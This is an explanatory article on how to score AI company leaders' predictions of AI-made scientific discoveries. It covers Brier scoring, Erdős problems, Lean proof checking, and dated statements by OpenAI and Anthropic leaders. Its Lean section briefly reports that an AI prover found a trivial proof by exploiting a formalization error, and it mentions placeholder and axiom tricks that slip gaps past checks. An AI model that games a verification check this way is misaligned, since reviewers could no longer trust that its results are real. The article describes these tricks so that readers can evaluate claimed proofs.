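# Predictions by AI company leaders that AI will make new mathematical and scientific discoveries

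## What these predictions are and how a forecast is scored

Between 2024 and 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and other artificial intelligence (AI) companies said publicly that AI systems would soon produce new scientific insights, proofs, drugs or physics. Some of these predictions include a date. In *AI progress and recommendations* (2025), published on 6 November, OpenAI wrote, "In 2026, we expect AI to be capable of making very small discoveries." Readers can check this prediction at the end of 2026, although they may disagree about what counts as "very small". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in a September 2024 essay that "the discovery of all of physics" would "eventually become commonplace", as Fortune (2024) reported. Because this prediction has no deadline, it can never be shown to have failed.

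People act on both sorts of prediction. Altman's 2024 essay appeared while OpenAI was raising more than $6 billion. In *An AI Call to Arms*, the technology writer M.G. Siegler called its promises vague and wondered whether Altman meant it to help close the round, though Siegler had no evidence that he did. OpenAI's 2025 post follows its forecast with advice for governments, including that most developers of AI at roughly today's level should face minimal additional regulation. Researchers also have to consider what the predictions mean for their careers. *Embracing AI and Formalization*, by the mathematician Jarod Alper, addresses colleagues who keep hearing that computers will take over proving theorems and who cannot see where they would find the time to learn the new tools.

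### Predictions, goals and hopes

A prediction is a statement that something will happen or become possible, with at least a rough date. A goal is something a company says it is trying to achieve by a date, without saying how likely it is to succeed. If a laboratory announces that it aims to have an AI system prove a certain theorem by December, and no proof appears by then, it has missed its goal but has not made a false prediction. Someone who expresses a hope claims only that something good may happen.

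One text can contain both predictions and speculation. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman predicted that 2026 "will likely see" systems capable of novel insights. Later in the essay, he speculated that by 2035 "maybe we will go from solving high-energy physics one year" to colonizing space the next. A summary that omits the "maybe" would misrepresent this speculation as a prediction.

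The predictions include capability claims and event claims. OpenAI's sentence about 2026 is a capability claim, meaning a prediction that AI systems will be able to do something, whether or not anyone sees it done. An event claim is a prediction that a particular thing will be done. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, made an event claim in July 2025. According to Israel Hayom (2025), he said he expected the company's model Grok to discover useful new technologies "no later than next year" and new physics almost certainly within two years.

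A single well-documented discovery can confirm either type of claim, but a lack of discoveries disproves only the claim that one will happen. If Musk's deadline passes and Grok has discovered nothing, Musk was wrong. If 2026 passes and nobody has seen a small discovery, OpenAI can still reply that its systems could have made one if someone had asked them the right question. An event cannot happen unless it is possible, so a capability claim is at least as likely to be true as the matching event claim. A speaker therefore deserves somewhat less credit when a capability claim comes true. Claims about internal models, which a company uses but has not released, are also harder to check because nobody outside the company can repeat the results.

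Whether an AI system is "able to" solve a problem can also depend on how many attempts the prediction allows. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Tom Adamczewski of the research organisation Epoch AI and the mathematician Thomas Bloom tested AI systems on 68 conjectures that were open as of August 2026. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in one of three. It never settled 63 of them.

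### Resolution criteria and the Brier score

Forecasters deal with such doubts by writing resolution criteria, the rules that decide whether a prediction came true. For OpenAI's sentence, they would have to decide what counts as a discovery, how small a "very small" one may be, who judges, and whether a system that merely helped a human researcher qualifies. The last question matters because elsewhere in the same post OpenAI writes of systems that discover new knowledge "either autonomously, or by making people more effective", which on the loosest reading would include a chatbot that speeds up a chemist's work.

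Adamczewski and Bloom's test shows how such rules affect a score. Each AI system got one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours, and had to prove the conjecture or its negation in a form that a computer could check. Astra refuted a conjecture dating from 1931, but the software had calculated its spending at an older model's prices. At Astra's actual prices the refutation had cost $405, which was over the limit, so Adamczewski and Bloom left it out of the score, which came to 2 of 68, or 3%. Further attempts, some with larger budgets, brought Astra's total to five conjectures, about 7%, and the whole effort cost over $220,000. Both percentages are correct, so without a written rule people would quote whichever one suited their view.

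Once the rules have settled the outcome, a forecast that came with a probability can receive a number. The usual choice is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 in a journal of meteorology:

(p − o)²

Here p is the probability the forecaster stated, and o is the outcome, 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. If it rains, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it stays dry, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A forecast of 100% would get a perfect 0 if it rained and the worst possible score, 1, if it didn't. A forecast of 50% gets 0.25 either way. The score for a series of forecasts is the average of the individual scores.

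The square is there for a reason: it makes honesty the best policy. Suppose the forecaster privately believes that the chance of rain is q but announces p. The score she should expect is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her forecast doesn't affect the second term on the right, and the first term is smallest when p = q. If she believes 70% and says 70%, she expects a score of 0.21. If she believes 70% and says 100%, she expects 0.30. Exaggerating worsens her score on average, even though it will improve her score on most days.

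A forecaster's score should be compared with what a simple forecast would get without any skill. In a town where it rains one day in five, a person who says "20%" every morning will average 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 they would get by always saying "50%". Predictions about AI need the same comparison because a forecast that AI will repeat what it did last year can get a very good score without any foresight. We also can't learn much from one score, since things with a 70% chance fail to happen three times in ten.

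Company leaders seldom give percentages. They say "we expect", "likely" or "almost certainly", and a scorer has to convert these words into numbers. The choice of number affects the score. If a prediction described as "almost certainly" true turns out to be wrong, it scores about 0.90 if the phrase is read as 95%, but 0.64 if it is read as 80%.

### Open problems, Erdős problems and Millennium Prize Problems

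Much of the evidence for these predictions comes from mathematics, where others can check a claimed result step by step. The most impressive claims concern open problems, which are questions with no published solution. A list of open problems may include some that have already been solved, because the person who maintains it hasn't seen the published solutions.

The gap between the two has caused trouble with the Erdős problems. Paul Erdős, a leading figure in number theory and combinatorics for most of the twentieth century, posed a great many questions, some with cash prizes. Bloom began collecting them on a website in early 2023, at first a couple of hundred and mainly for his own use (Quanta Magazine, 2026). By 17 October 2026 the collection had grown to 1,221 problems. Willems, in *Erdős problems in the AI era*, counts 576 of these as resolved and 645 as open or unresolved. The resolved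 problems include all those that people settled without machine help.

Bloom notes on the site that "open" reflects his current belief and that there may be literature he does not know. The mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about one of the problems listed as open, and it pointed him to an existing reference. He and Mark Sellke, a mathematician who had gone to work for OpenAI, then used it to find existing solutions to nine more. Scientific American later reported that AI tools had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column within months, mostly through literature searches like these. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is not a new discovery.

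Even the problems that really are open vary enormously in importance. Bloom has criticised the use of his list as a measure of AI progress, and he and Adamczewski write that many of the problems AI solved were obscure and could be solved with straightforward modifications of well-known techniques. The most prominent exception he makes is the unit distance conjecture, a famous question in geometry. OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026 that an AI had disproved it, and Bloom counts that result as part of a watershed. So "AI has solved an Erdős problem" can describe a minor result or a major one, depending on the problem.

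The Clay Mathematics Institute named seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for solving each. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the one on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, according to a blog post published the next day, Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026).

### What a Lean proof establishes

Many recent AI proofs also have a version in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that Leonardo de Moura first developed at Microsoft in 2013. Formalizing a proof means rewriting it as code that Lean can verify, as the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) explains.

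Somebody first writes the statement of the theorem in Lean, using definitions from a shared library such as Mathlib. Then a person or an AI system writes the proof. Lean converts the proof into a form that its kernel, a small program at its core, can check against the definitions, earlier theorems and axioms in use. In *Lean*, notes from a lecture at MIT, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe this as a small trusted kernel checking untrusted proofs. The check doesn't depend on the prover's reputation, so it suits AI systems, which can sound confident when they are wrong.

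Until recently, formalizing proofs was too much work for almost anyone to do routinely. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook quotes a 2005 estimate by Henk Barendregt and Freek Wiedijk that formalizing one page of an undergraduate textbook takes about one working week. AI systems now write the code themselves, which has made formal proofs much easier to produce but has also created a new worry about proofs that no human has read.

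An author can cheat in Lean by leaving a gap with a placeholder called "sorry", or by adding an axiom that assumes what is to be proved. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers describe increasingly strict checks against this. A user can list the axioms behind a theorem and confirm that only Lean's three standard ones appear, or run the stored proof through the kernel again. For the riskiest cases, a tool called Comparator compiles the suspect proof in isolation and confirms that it proves exactly the same statement as a trusted copy. The developers group unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones, as code that may be deliberately misleading. Adamczewski and Bloom accepted only proofs that had passed Comparator.

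No tool of this kind can check whether the formal statement says what mathematicians meant. People have to check that, and it is easy to get wrong. Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for natural numbers, and a translator who forgets this can turn a hard conjecture into a trivial one. The hypotheses may also contradict each other, in which case the theorem is true only because nothing satisfies them. The mathematician Terence Tao warned in February 2026 that subtle errors in the statement can let a claim through on a technicality, particularly when an AI wrote both the statement and the proof. The mathematician John Baez noted that Aristotle, a program from the company Harmonic, found a trivial proof of Erdős problem #480 by exploiting an error in the problem's formalization.

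Sometimes the difficulty is in the original question. When an AI solved Erdős problem #728 more or less on its own, Tao described the result as a solution "in the spirit of the problem", because users of Bloom's website had had to reconstruct what the problem intended. The only available remedy is human review. Software translated 18 statements into Lean for the test of 68 conjectures, and Bloom checked each one against the problem it was supposed to represent.

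If the statement is right and the checks are clean, a Lean proof gives about as much confidence in a theorem as anyone could want. It doesn't show whether the theorem is new or interesting, or what the machine's share was, meaning how much of the work (choosing the problem, finding the idea, proving, checking) the AI did rather than people. The lack of a Lean proof is weak evidence against a result, because a system may find a correct argument and still fail to formalize it, for example when it relies on standard results that Mathlib does not yet contain.

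### The order of work

Judging a leader's prediction takes five steps. The first is to collect the exact words, with their date and hedges. The second is to write the resolution criteria and put a number on phrases like "pretty confident", preferably before looking at what happened, since anyone who knows the outcome will be tempted to bend the criteria towards it. The third is to check the evidence, keeping in mind Tao's complaint, which Adamczewski and Bloom repeat, that developers announce their successes and not their failures, so the public doesn't know how many attempts were made. The fourth is to score the prediction, which is mostly arithmetic. The speaker's incentives come last because they affect how far to trust the next prediction, not whether the previous one came true.

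## What OpenAI's leaders predicted

In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman gave no date for "the discovery of all of physics", but he gave a loose one for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. "It is possible that we will have superintelligence in a few thousand days (!)," he wrote, as quoted in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'* (Morris, 2024). Two thousand days from the essay would end in March 2030, and five thousand in June 2038. A scorer would have to pick a date, but the choice would hardly matter, because Altman called the outcome only "possible", which could be true even if superintelligence never arrived.

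### The essays of early 2025

Altman (2025) wrote in *Reflections*, posted on 5 January 2025, that OpenAI was "now confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across many kinds of work. He didn't say when OpenAI would finish building it. He also wrote that superintelligent tools "could massively accelerate scientific discovery and innovation", but didn't say when. His one dated forecast was that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, "may" join the workforce in 2025.

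Five weeks later, in *Three Observations*, Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" but defined it as a system that can tackle "increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". He expected that scientific progress would "likely be much faster" as a result. He also wrote that "we can now imagine a world where we cure all diseases", which is a hope rather than a prediction. He expected less of a future software-engineering agent, which "will not have the biggest new ideas" and would need a lot of human supervision.

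### What 2026 would bring

In spring 2025, Altman said he expected "AIs discovering new stuff" in 2026, and added that "maybe we have AIs make some very large scientific discoveries", or help humans make them. He was answering an audience question at Sequoia Capital's AI Ascent event about where most of the value in AI would come from over the next twelve months. The transcript, *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’* (2025), shows that he also expected 2025 to be the year of agents, especially for coding, and robots to start creating serious economic value in 2027. He called the whole answer an "off the top of my head kind of guess".

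On 10 June Altman published the same sequence in *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that agents had arrived in 2025 and that "2026 will likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights." Robots that can do tasks in the real world "may" follow in 2027. The forecast for 2026 was more confident than before, with "likely" replacing "maybe", but less ambitious, since it no longer mentioned very large discoveries.

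In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, the blogger thezvi called Altman's forecast bold, depending on what "novel insights" means. The term could cover insights of any size, and on a loose reading OpenAI already claimed to have systems that met this description. According to the news site Tech.az, co-founder Greg Brockman said that o3 and o4-mini, two models the company introduced in April, were already helping scientists generate new and useful ideas. Altman wrote in the June essay that "the tools we have already built" would help people find further scientific insights. His forecast goes further than these claims only if the systems of 2026 find the insights themselves, which is roughly what "figure out" suggests.

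In September 2025 Altman made two statements that went well beyond predicting insights. The first was in *Abundant Intelligence*, a 23 September post about building data centers: "Maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Ten gigawatts is about the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Altman made the cure conditional on AI staying on the path OpenAI expected, said "maybe" and gave no deadline, so he was speculating rather than predicting.

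Altman made the other prediction in an interview with the German newspaper Die Welt, reported in *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). He said that in "another couple of years" it would become "very plausible" for AI to make "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own", which points to about autumn 2027. This is a much stronger claim than the June essay's prediction of novel insights, because a competent researcher might soon have reached such an insight without AI. Altman said that discoveries beyond human ability would start to feel like something he could properly call superintelligence. A year earlier, he had thought superintelligence possible in a few thousand days, and even two thousand days from then would be 2030.

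In the same interview he said he would be "very surprised" if by 2030 there were no extraordinarily capable models doing "things that we ourselves cannot do". The prediction is heavily hedged, and it is also loose, since chess programs have for decades done something that people cannot. Fortune presented it in a headline as a prediction that AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030. The magazine ran the story on 26 September 2025 and published a version of it again on 21 June 2026, so anyone collecting Altman's predictions could easily count this one twice.

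At a conference on 17 October, the economist Tyler Cowen asked Altman about GPT-6, which had not yet been released. Altman said that GPT-5 had given people their first "glimmer of AI doing new science" (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). He described the results as "very tiny things", such as a new idea or useful help with a paper. He saw "a chance" that the next model would bring a leap, so that "5 has these tiny glimmers and 6 can really do it". He ruled out scientific labs getting GPT-6 before the end of 2025 but gave no later date. The prediction therefore can't be checked until GPT-6 is released, and OpenAI decides which model gets that name.

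### The research intern and the automated researcher

OpenAI gave its most precise dates in a livestream on 28 October 2025, *Sam, Jakub, and Wojciech on the future of OpenAI with audience Q&A* (Altman, Pachocki and Zaremba, 2025), which presented what the speakers called the company's internal goals. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, said OpenAI was planning for "quite capable AI research interns that can meaningfully accelerate our researchers" by September 2026. He said it was looking towards "a meaningful, fully automated AI researcher", able to deliver larger research projects autonomously, by March 2028. He said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them".

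Both goals concern research on AI itself. A system could meet the first by speeding up OpenAI's own experiments without contributing anything to mathematics or biology. Pachocki did say that OpenAI organizes its whole research programme around the potential to accelerate scientific discovery. He also thought it "possible" that superintelligence was less than a decade away, but he set no date for a discovery outside AI research.

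Altman returned to the same two dates a few minutes later. "We may be totally wrong," he said, adding that OpenAI had set goals before and "missed them miserably". Still, he thought it "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. He made a stronger claim later in the same presentation, when he discussed the data centers OpenAI would need if Pachocki's work came to fruition, "which we think it will".

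Pachocki described his dates only as goals, though The Information called them a "very specific prediction". Altman's use of "plausible" is closer to a prediction, but a weak one.

Altman also announced that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls the company, would initially commit $25 billion to using AI to help cure disease and to what OpenAI calls AI resilience, meaning protection against AI's risks and disruptions. This was a pledge of money rather than a forecast, and he gave no date for any cure.

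### From "very small discoveries" to "breakthroughs"

On 6 November, nine days after the livestream, OpenAI forecast that by 2026 AI would be "capable of making very small discoveries". Less than five months earlier, in his June essay, Altman had written of "novel insights". Both forecasts concern what AI would be able to do in 2026, and their hedges, "will likely see" and "we expect", are about equally strong, but the November forecast describes a smaller achievement. A system that proved one minor lemma would satisfy it, while readers of the June essay could reasonably have hoped for more. In the spring, Altman had talked of "very large" discoveries.

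The November forecast also went little beyond what Altman had already claimed. Three weeks earlier, he had told Cowen that GPT-5 was doing "very tiny things" in science, and the company now expected "very small discoveries" the following year. If the two claims differ, it must be in how much of the work the AI does. None of this proves that anyone at OpenAI had become less optimistic. A company is likely to choose its words more carefully in an official post than its chief executive does on a stage, and a "maybe" about very large discoveries is compatible with expecting very small ones.

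OpenAI was also "pretty confident we will have systems that can make more significant discoveries" in "2028 and beyond", though it said it could "of course be wrong". This prediction has no deadline, because "beyond" would include a system that arrived in 2034. It sets a low bar too, since the discoveries only have to be more significant than very small ones. OpenAI also wrote in the post that current systems seemed closer to being 80% of the way to an AI researcher than 20%. The 80% is an impression of how far the work has come, not a probability.

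Business Today (2025) reported OpenAI's predictions in stronger terms than the original post. It said OpenAI expected systems capable of "major breakthroughs" by 2028, whereas the post gave "in 2028 and beyond" as the timeframe for "more significant discoveries". The article also shortened "very small" to "small" and attributed the statements to Altman personally, although the post names only OpenAI as its author.

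OpenAI's wording also grew stronger by the end of 2025. In OpenAI's *Ten years* (2025), an anniversary post of 11 December, Altman wrote, "In ten more years, I believe we are almost certain to build superintelligence." December 2035 is about 4,100 days after *The Intelligence Age*, so the new date still fits a generous reading of "a few thousand days", but Altman had changed "possible" to "almost certain". Pachocki had used "possible" for nearly the same span of time only six weeks before the post. Altman also wrote that he expected "much more extraordinary things" in 2026, which is too vague to score.

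A week later Chan Park, who headed OpenAI's policy work in the United States and Canada, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *Strengthening American Scientific Innovation with AI*, Park (2025) called 2026 "the Year of AI and Science" and "the moment when artificial intelligence begins unlocking breakthroughs in scientific discovery". In its November post, six weeks earlier, the company had written of "very small discoveries". The phrase "begins unlocking" makes Park's prediction harder to prove wrong, since a breakthrough could come years after someone begins to unlock it. But government officials who read only the letter would have expected much more from 2026 than readers of the November post.

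Park was more specific about how AI would help researchers. He expected the models of 2026 to draw together work from different fields, help plan experiments and cut research cycles "from days or weeks to hours". The last prediction could be measured if OpenAI said which research cycles it meant. He compared the expected change to AI's effect on software development in 2025. He also listed what the government should do "to ensure that 2026 is the Year of AI and Science", including giving researchers access to advanced AI. This made the forecast partly conditional on policy, so OpenAI could attribute a disappointing year to the government's failure to act.

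Park added that in his examples of work with GPT-5, AI "didn't replace scientists" but helped them. OpenAI had reason to be careful, because Kevin Weil, who led its science programme, had withdrawn a post about the Erdős problems that autumn. The company kept to the same theme in its January 2026 report, *AI as a Scientific Collaborator*. The report counted about 1.3 million people using ChatGPT each week for advanced science and mathematics, and an average of 8.4 million weekly messages on those subjects. These figures measure use of ChatGPT, not how many discoveries people made with it.

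### Altman's statements in 2026

In July 2026 Altman said on the Relentless podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Fortune (2026), which reported the remark, describes the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. Altman had come close to making the same claim in June 2025, when he wrote that humanity was "past the event horizon" and that "the takeoff has started". The 2026 claim is about the present, but it can't be checked because people don't agree on what would count as a singularity.

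In August, he predicted in TIME that OpenAI would have AGI internally by the end of the year. In October, he predicted a treatment candidate for a major disease within a couple of years, and in November he said that discovery was closer than he had expected. These are paraphrases, and anyone scoring the predictions would need his exact words.

The three statements differ a good deal in how easy they are to check. The August prediction has a firm deadline, but it concerns a term that Altman himself had called weakly defined, and a system "inside" the company may be an internal model that outsiders cannot test. Outsiders could examine a treatment candidate, but that is much less than the cures he had imagined in 2025, since a candidate still has to get through clinical trials and most fail. The November remark describes how his own expectations had changed and gives no date.

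In September, between the first two of these, OpenAI declared its intern goal met. It defined a research intern as a system that could do "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In October 2025, Pachocki had said that the interns would "meaningfully accelerate" OpenAI's researchers. A system might meet the later definition without speeding anyone up much.

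The wording of the 2028 goal had also changed. Pachocki had spoken of a "fully automated" researcher that would deliver projects autonomously. OpenAI now aimed for an automated researcher that "can work under human supervision". The date was still March 2028, but the new wording would allow more human involvement. OpenAI may have added supervision for safety, since it wrote that it wanted to build the system "safely". Anyone judging in 2028 whether OpenAI met the goal will have to decide which version to use. Engadget's report on the announcement quoted Altman's word "plausible" from the earlier livestream.

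Altman made his latest forecast on 1 December 2026 at AWS re:Invent, the annual conference of Amazon Web Services. He noted how much AI progress had accelerated during the year and expected it to accelerate again. By the end of 2027, he said, "what we expect AI to do will just have totally changed", according to Business Standard (2026). He did not hedge, but he was predicting a change in people's expectations, so checking the forecast would require comparing surveys from 2026 and 2027.

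He was a little more concrete about OpenAI's next class of models. "It'll help us be able to engineer, build new things, discover new science," he said. This describes AI helping people make discoveries, whereas in November 2025 the company had expected AI to be capable of making small discoveries itself. Business Standard also paraphrases him as saying that these models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe. He remarked that few people at the start of 2026 had expected AI to tackle the hardest problems in mathematics or discover new knowledge, although two weeks before the year began, OpenAI had been telling the White House to expect scientific breakthroughs.

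### The statements in order

Quotation marks in the table enclose the speakers' own words.

| Date | Speaker and occasion | Key words | Hedge | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Altman, *The Intelligence Age* | Superintelligence "in a few thousand days" | "It is possible" | About 2030 to 2038 |
| 5 January 2025 | Altman, *Reflections* | "we know how to build AGI" | "now confident" | None |
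| 9 February 2025 | Altman, *Three Observations* | Scientific progress "much faster than it is today" | "likely" | None |
| Spring 2025 | Altman at Sequoia Capital's AI Ascent | "some very large scientific discoveries" | "maybe"; a guess | 2026 |
| 10 June 2025 | Altman, *The Gentle Singularity* | Systems that "can figure out novel insights" | "will likely see" | 2026 |
| 23 September 2025 | Altman, *Abundant Intelligence* | "figure out how to cure cancer" | "Maybe", given 10 gigawatts | None |
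| September 2025 | Altman to Die Welt, reported by Quiroz-Gutierrez | "scientific discoveries that humans cannot make on their own" | "very plausible" | About autumn 2027 |
| September 2025 | Same interview | Models doing "things that we ourselves cannot do" | "very surprised" if not | 2030 |
| 17 October 2025 | Altman on Conversations with Tyler | GPT-6 "can really do it" (new science) | "a chance" | Release of GPT-6 |
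| 28 October 2025 | Pachocki and Altman, livestream | AI research intern | Goal; "plausible" | September 2026 |
| 28 October 2025 | Pachocki and Altman, livestream | "fully automated AI researcher" (Pachocki) | Goal; "plausible" | March 2028 |
| 6 November 2025 | OpenAI, company post | "very small discoveries" | "we expect" | 2026 |
| 6 November 2025 | Same post | "more significant discoveries" | "pretty confident"; could "be wrong" | "2028 and beyond" |
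| 11 December 2025 | Altman, *Ten years* | "build superintelligence" | "almost certain" | December 2035 |
| 18 December 2025 | Park, letter to the White House | "begins unlocking breakthroughs in scientific discovery" | "OpenAI sees" | 2026 |
| July 2026 | Altman on the Relentless podcast | "in the singularity" | None | Already true, he said |
| August 2026 | Altman in TIME | AGI inside OpenAI | Paraphrase only | End of 2026 |
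| September 2026 | OpenAI, company post | Automated AI researcher "under human supervision" | Goal; "strong progress" | March 2028 |
| October 2026 | Altman | Treatment candidate for a major disease | Paraphrase only | About autumn 2028 |
| November 2026 | Altman | Discovery closer than he had expected | Paraphrase only | None |
| 1 December 2026 | Altman at AWS re:Invent, reported by Business Standard | What we expect of AI "will just have totally changed" | None | End of 2027 |
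| 1 December 2026 | Same talk | Next models will help us "discover new science" | None | None |

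## What leaders at Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and elsewhere predicted

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, dislikes the term AGI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he instead defined "powerful AI" as a system "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields". It could prove unsolved mathematical theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It could also do anything a person can do through a computer, work alone for weeks on a task and direct laboratory equipment. Its owner could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarized this as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

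Amodei's definition of powerful AI requires all of these properties. Proving an unsolved theorem is one example of one property, so an AI that does this may still be far from meeting the definition.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wrote in October 2024 that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. He was giving the earliest date he thought plausible, not the date he expected, so his statement would still be true if powerful AI first appeared in 2035.

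### Fifty to a hundred years of biology in five to ten

Amodei's main prediction in the essay was that, within 5 to 10 years of its arrival, powerful AI would bring about the progress that human biologists would otherwise have made over the next 50 to 100 years. The prediction doesn't apply if powerful AI never arrives. On what he called an aggressive timeline, the results would come 7 to 12 years after the essay, between late 2031 and late 2036.

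Unlike most of the leaders, Amodei gave an argument for his forecast. He guessed that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring living systems or intervening in them, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of all progress in biology. He claimed that many more talented researchers could make them at least ten times as often. He pointed out that the same few people tend to make such discoveries repeatedly, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many of the discoveries also came later than they could have. Scientists had known since the 1980s about CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. Most of the discoveries don't depend on one another, so many copies of an AI could pursue them at once. At ten times the usual pace, 5 to 10 years of work would produce 50 to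 100 years of progress.

The doubtful step is from faster discoveries to faster progress overall. Amodei assumed that everything else in biology and medicine "mostly follows from" major discoveries. If they instead account for half of progress, and the other half continues at its old pace, the new rate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times the old one. Then 5 to 10 years would yield roughly 28 to 55 years of progress, which is mostly below his range.

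He didn't think intelligence could overcome every obstacle. Experiments on animals take months and experiments on people take years, and he was "very skeptical" that AI could deliver a century of progress in a single year. He was more hopeful about clinical trials. He thought they are slow mostly because drugs that barely work have to be tested in large studies. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID in nine months, and he thought a delay of about a year per drug was compatible with his forecast.

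The comparison would be hard to score because nobody can observe what biologists would have achieved by 2100 without AI. Amodei listed the advances he expected as a guide, but said the list would "almost certainly prove wrong in the details".

### What Anthropic told the US government

On 6 March 2025 Anthropic answered a White House request for advice on a national AI plan. Anthropic (2025) wrote in its submission that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". In a post about the submission, the company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic attributed this expectation to Amodei's essay, where he had said only that 2026 was possible. The post also gave a narrower window than the submission, leaving out most of 2027.

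Anthropic made a firmer prediction than either of these in the submission's introduction: "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration." The administration's term ends in January 2029. Anthropic used the forecast to argue for tighter export controls on chips and for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027.

By March 2025, Anthropic had also relaxed the definition of powerful AI that Amodei had given in October 2024. Powerful AI now had to match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, whereas Amodei had required it to be smarter than them. The company left out his mentions of proving unsolved theorems and running millions of copies. A system could therefore meet the new definition but not the old one, so each prediction is best scored against the definition that came with it.

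### Amodei's essays of 2026

In January 2026, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that powerful AI could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out. He saw "a decent chance" that it would arrive in one to two years and "a very strong chance" that it would come in the next few. Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, published on 26 January 2026, described this as a "strong belief" that the world would face such systems within a year or two, which is much more confident than "a decent chance".

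He based this on the scaling laws, the observation that AI systems improve predictably as developers add computing power and training. He acknowledged that the trend might not continue. As evidence of progress so far, he wrote that AI models were "beginning to make progress in solving unsolved mathematical problems" and that some of the best engineers he knew were handing over almost all their coding. He also thought that AI might be one to two years from building its own next generation autonomously. That would happen by January 2028, shortly before OpenAI's March 2028 target for an automated researcher.

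Amodei also posed a thought experiment about national security, asking readers to suppose that a country of 50 million geniuses appeared in about 2027. This could easily be mistaken for a forecast.

By June, Amodei was more confident, but on one condition. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that if the scaling laws held for "only a year or two longer", "we are likely to get" powerful AI. The end of his window had also moved, from January 2028 ("one to two years" from January 2026) to mid-2028 ("a year or two" from June). This isn't necessarily a failed forecast, since in January he had left room for a later date. But a leader can keep predicting something within a year or two indefinitely, so a scorer has to hold each prediction to its own date.

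The June essay is also more specific about medicine. Amodei thought AI would probably bring many more drug candidates into the regulatory pipeline, with larger benefits from each drug and some candidates for diseases that nobody has ever treated successfully. These outcomes could be counted, but he gave no numbers or dates. He wrote that drugs typically take 7 to 8 years to get through the pipeline and warned that without reform AI would "simply jam or overload this system".

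### From faster progress to cures

In August 2026 Amodei dropped the condition, writing on X that he believed "it will actually be possible to cure most human disease in ~5-10 years", according to CBS News' *Anthropic is betting AI can help conquer disease and generate big bucks*. He conceded that this might sound crazy, even to biologists. That period ends between 2031 and 2036, counting from the post. His earlier statements implied later dates, between 2032 and 2038, if powerful AI was a year or two away in June and its effects on medicine would take another 5 to 10 years.

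That month he also criticised such promises. In a post quoted by Kalinic in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei Promises 'Age of Miracles'*, he wrote that telling people AI will cure cancer is "more a cliché than it is inspiring" and that most people think it is deceptive. On 16 August, Constantin (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei admits AI companies have not delivered on their promises* that Amodei considered this failure to deliver the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own.

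Anthropic released a video for investors on 10 November, shortly before it sold shares to the public. In it Amodei said of cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness that "these will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Financial Express, *‘Cancer, Alzheimer’s will be relics of the past’*). In August he had claimed that curing most disease would be possible. His November claim that these diseases would actually become relics of the past is much harder to fulfil. If scientists had found a cure by 2036 but few patients had received it, that would satisfy only the August claim.

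He was more cautious nine days later, when Anthropic's shares began trading. Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety* quotes him as saying that sufficiently powerful AI "could compress a century of scientific and medical progress into a decade". He didn't say when the decade would begin, and he noted that current results were early and that clinical trials take time. This was close to his 2024 prediction, but it covered science in general rather than only biology and medicine. Anthropic's prospectus, the legal document for the share sale, described AI as "potentially curing" such diseases, and the passage CBS News quotes gives no deadline.

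### The drug makers' objections

Drug developers rejected the November timetable. Dave Ricks, the chief executive of Eli Lilly, said it would be amazing but "I think it's not likely". He argued that biologists still know very little of what they would need to know, and that randomized human trials are the slowest part of the work. Jeff Leiden, the executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called such timelines "complete BS". He said Vertex had tried roughly 50 AI companies on about 10,000 compounds, and none had produced a working drug on its own. Kalinic, who collected these replies, also quotes the computational chemist Rich Law, who estimated that data exists for less than 1% of biology.

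The strongest figure against Amodei's prediction came from an X user, who reported that the 20 most recently approved drugs took an average of 14 years to go from the first test in humans to approval. At that pace, a drug that entered human testing on the day of the video would reach patients in 2040, four years too late for his prediction.

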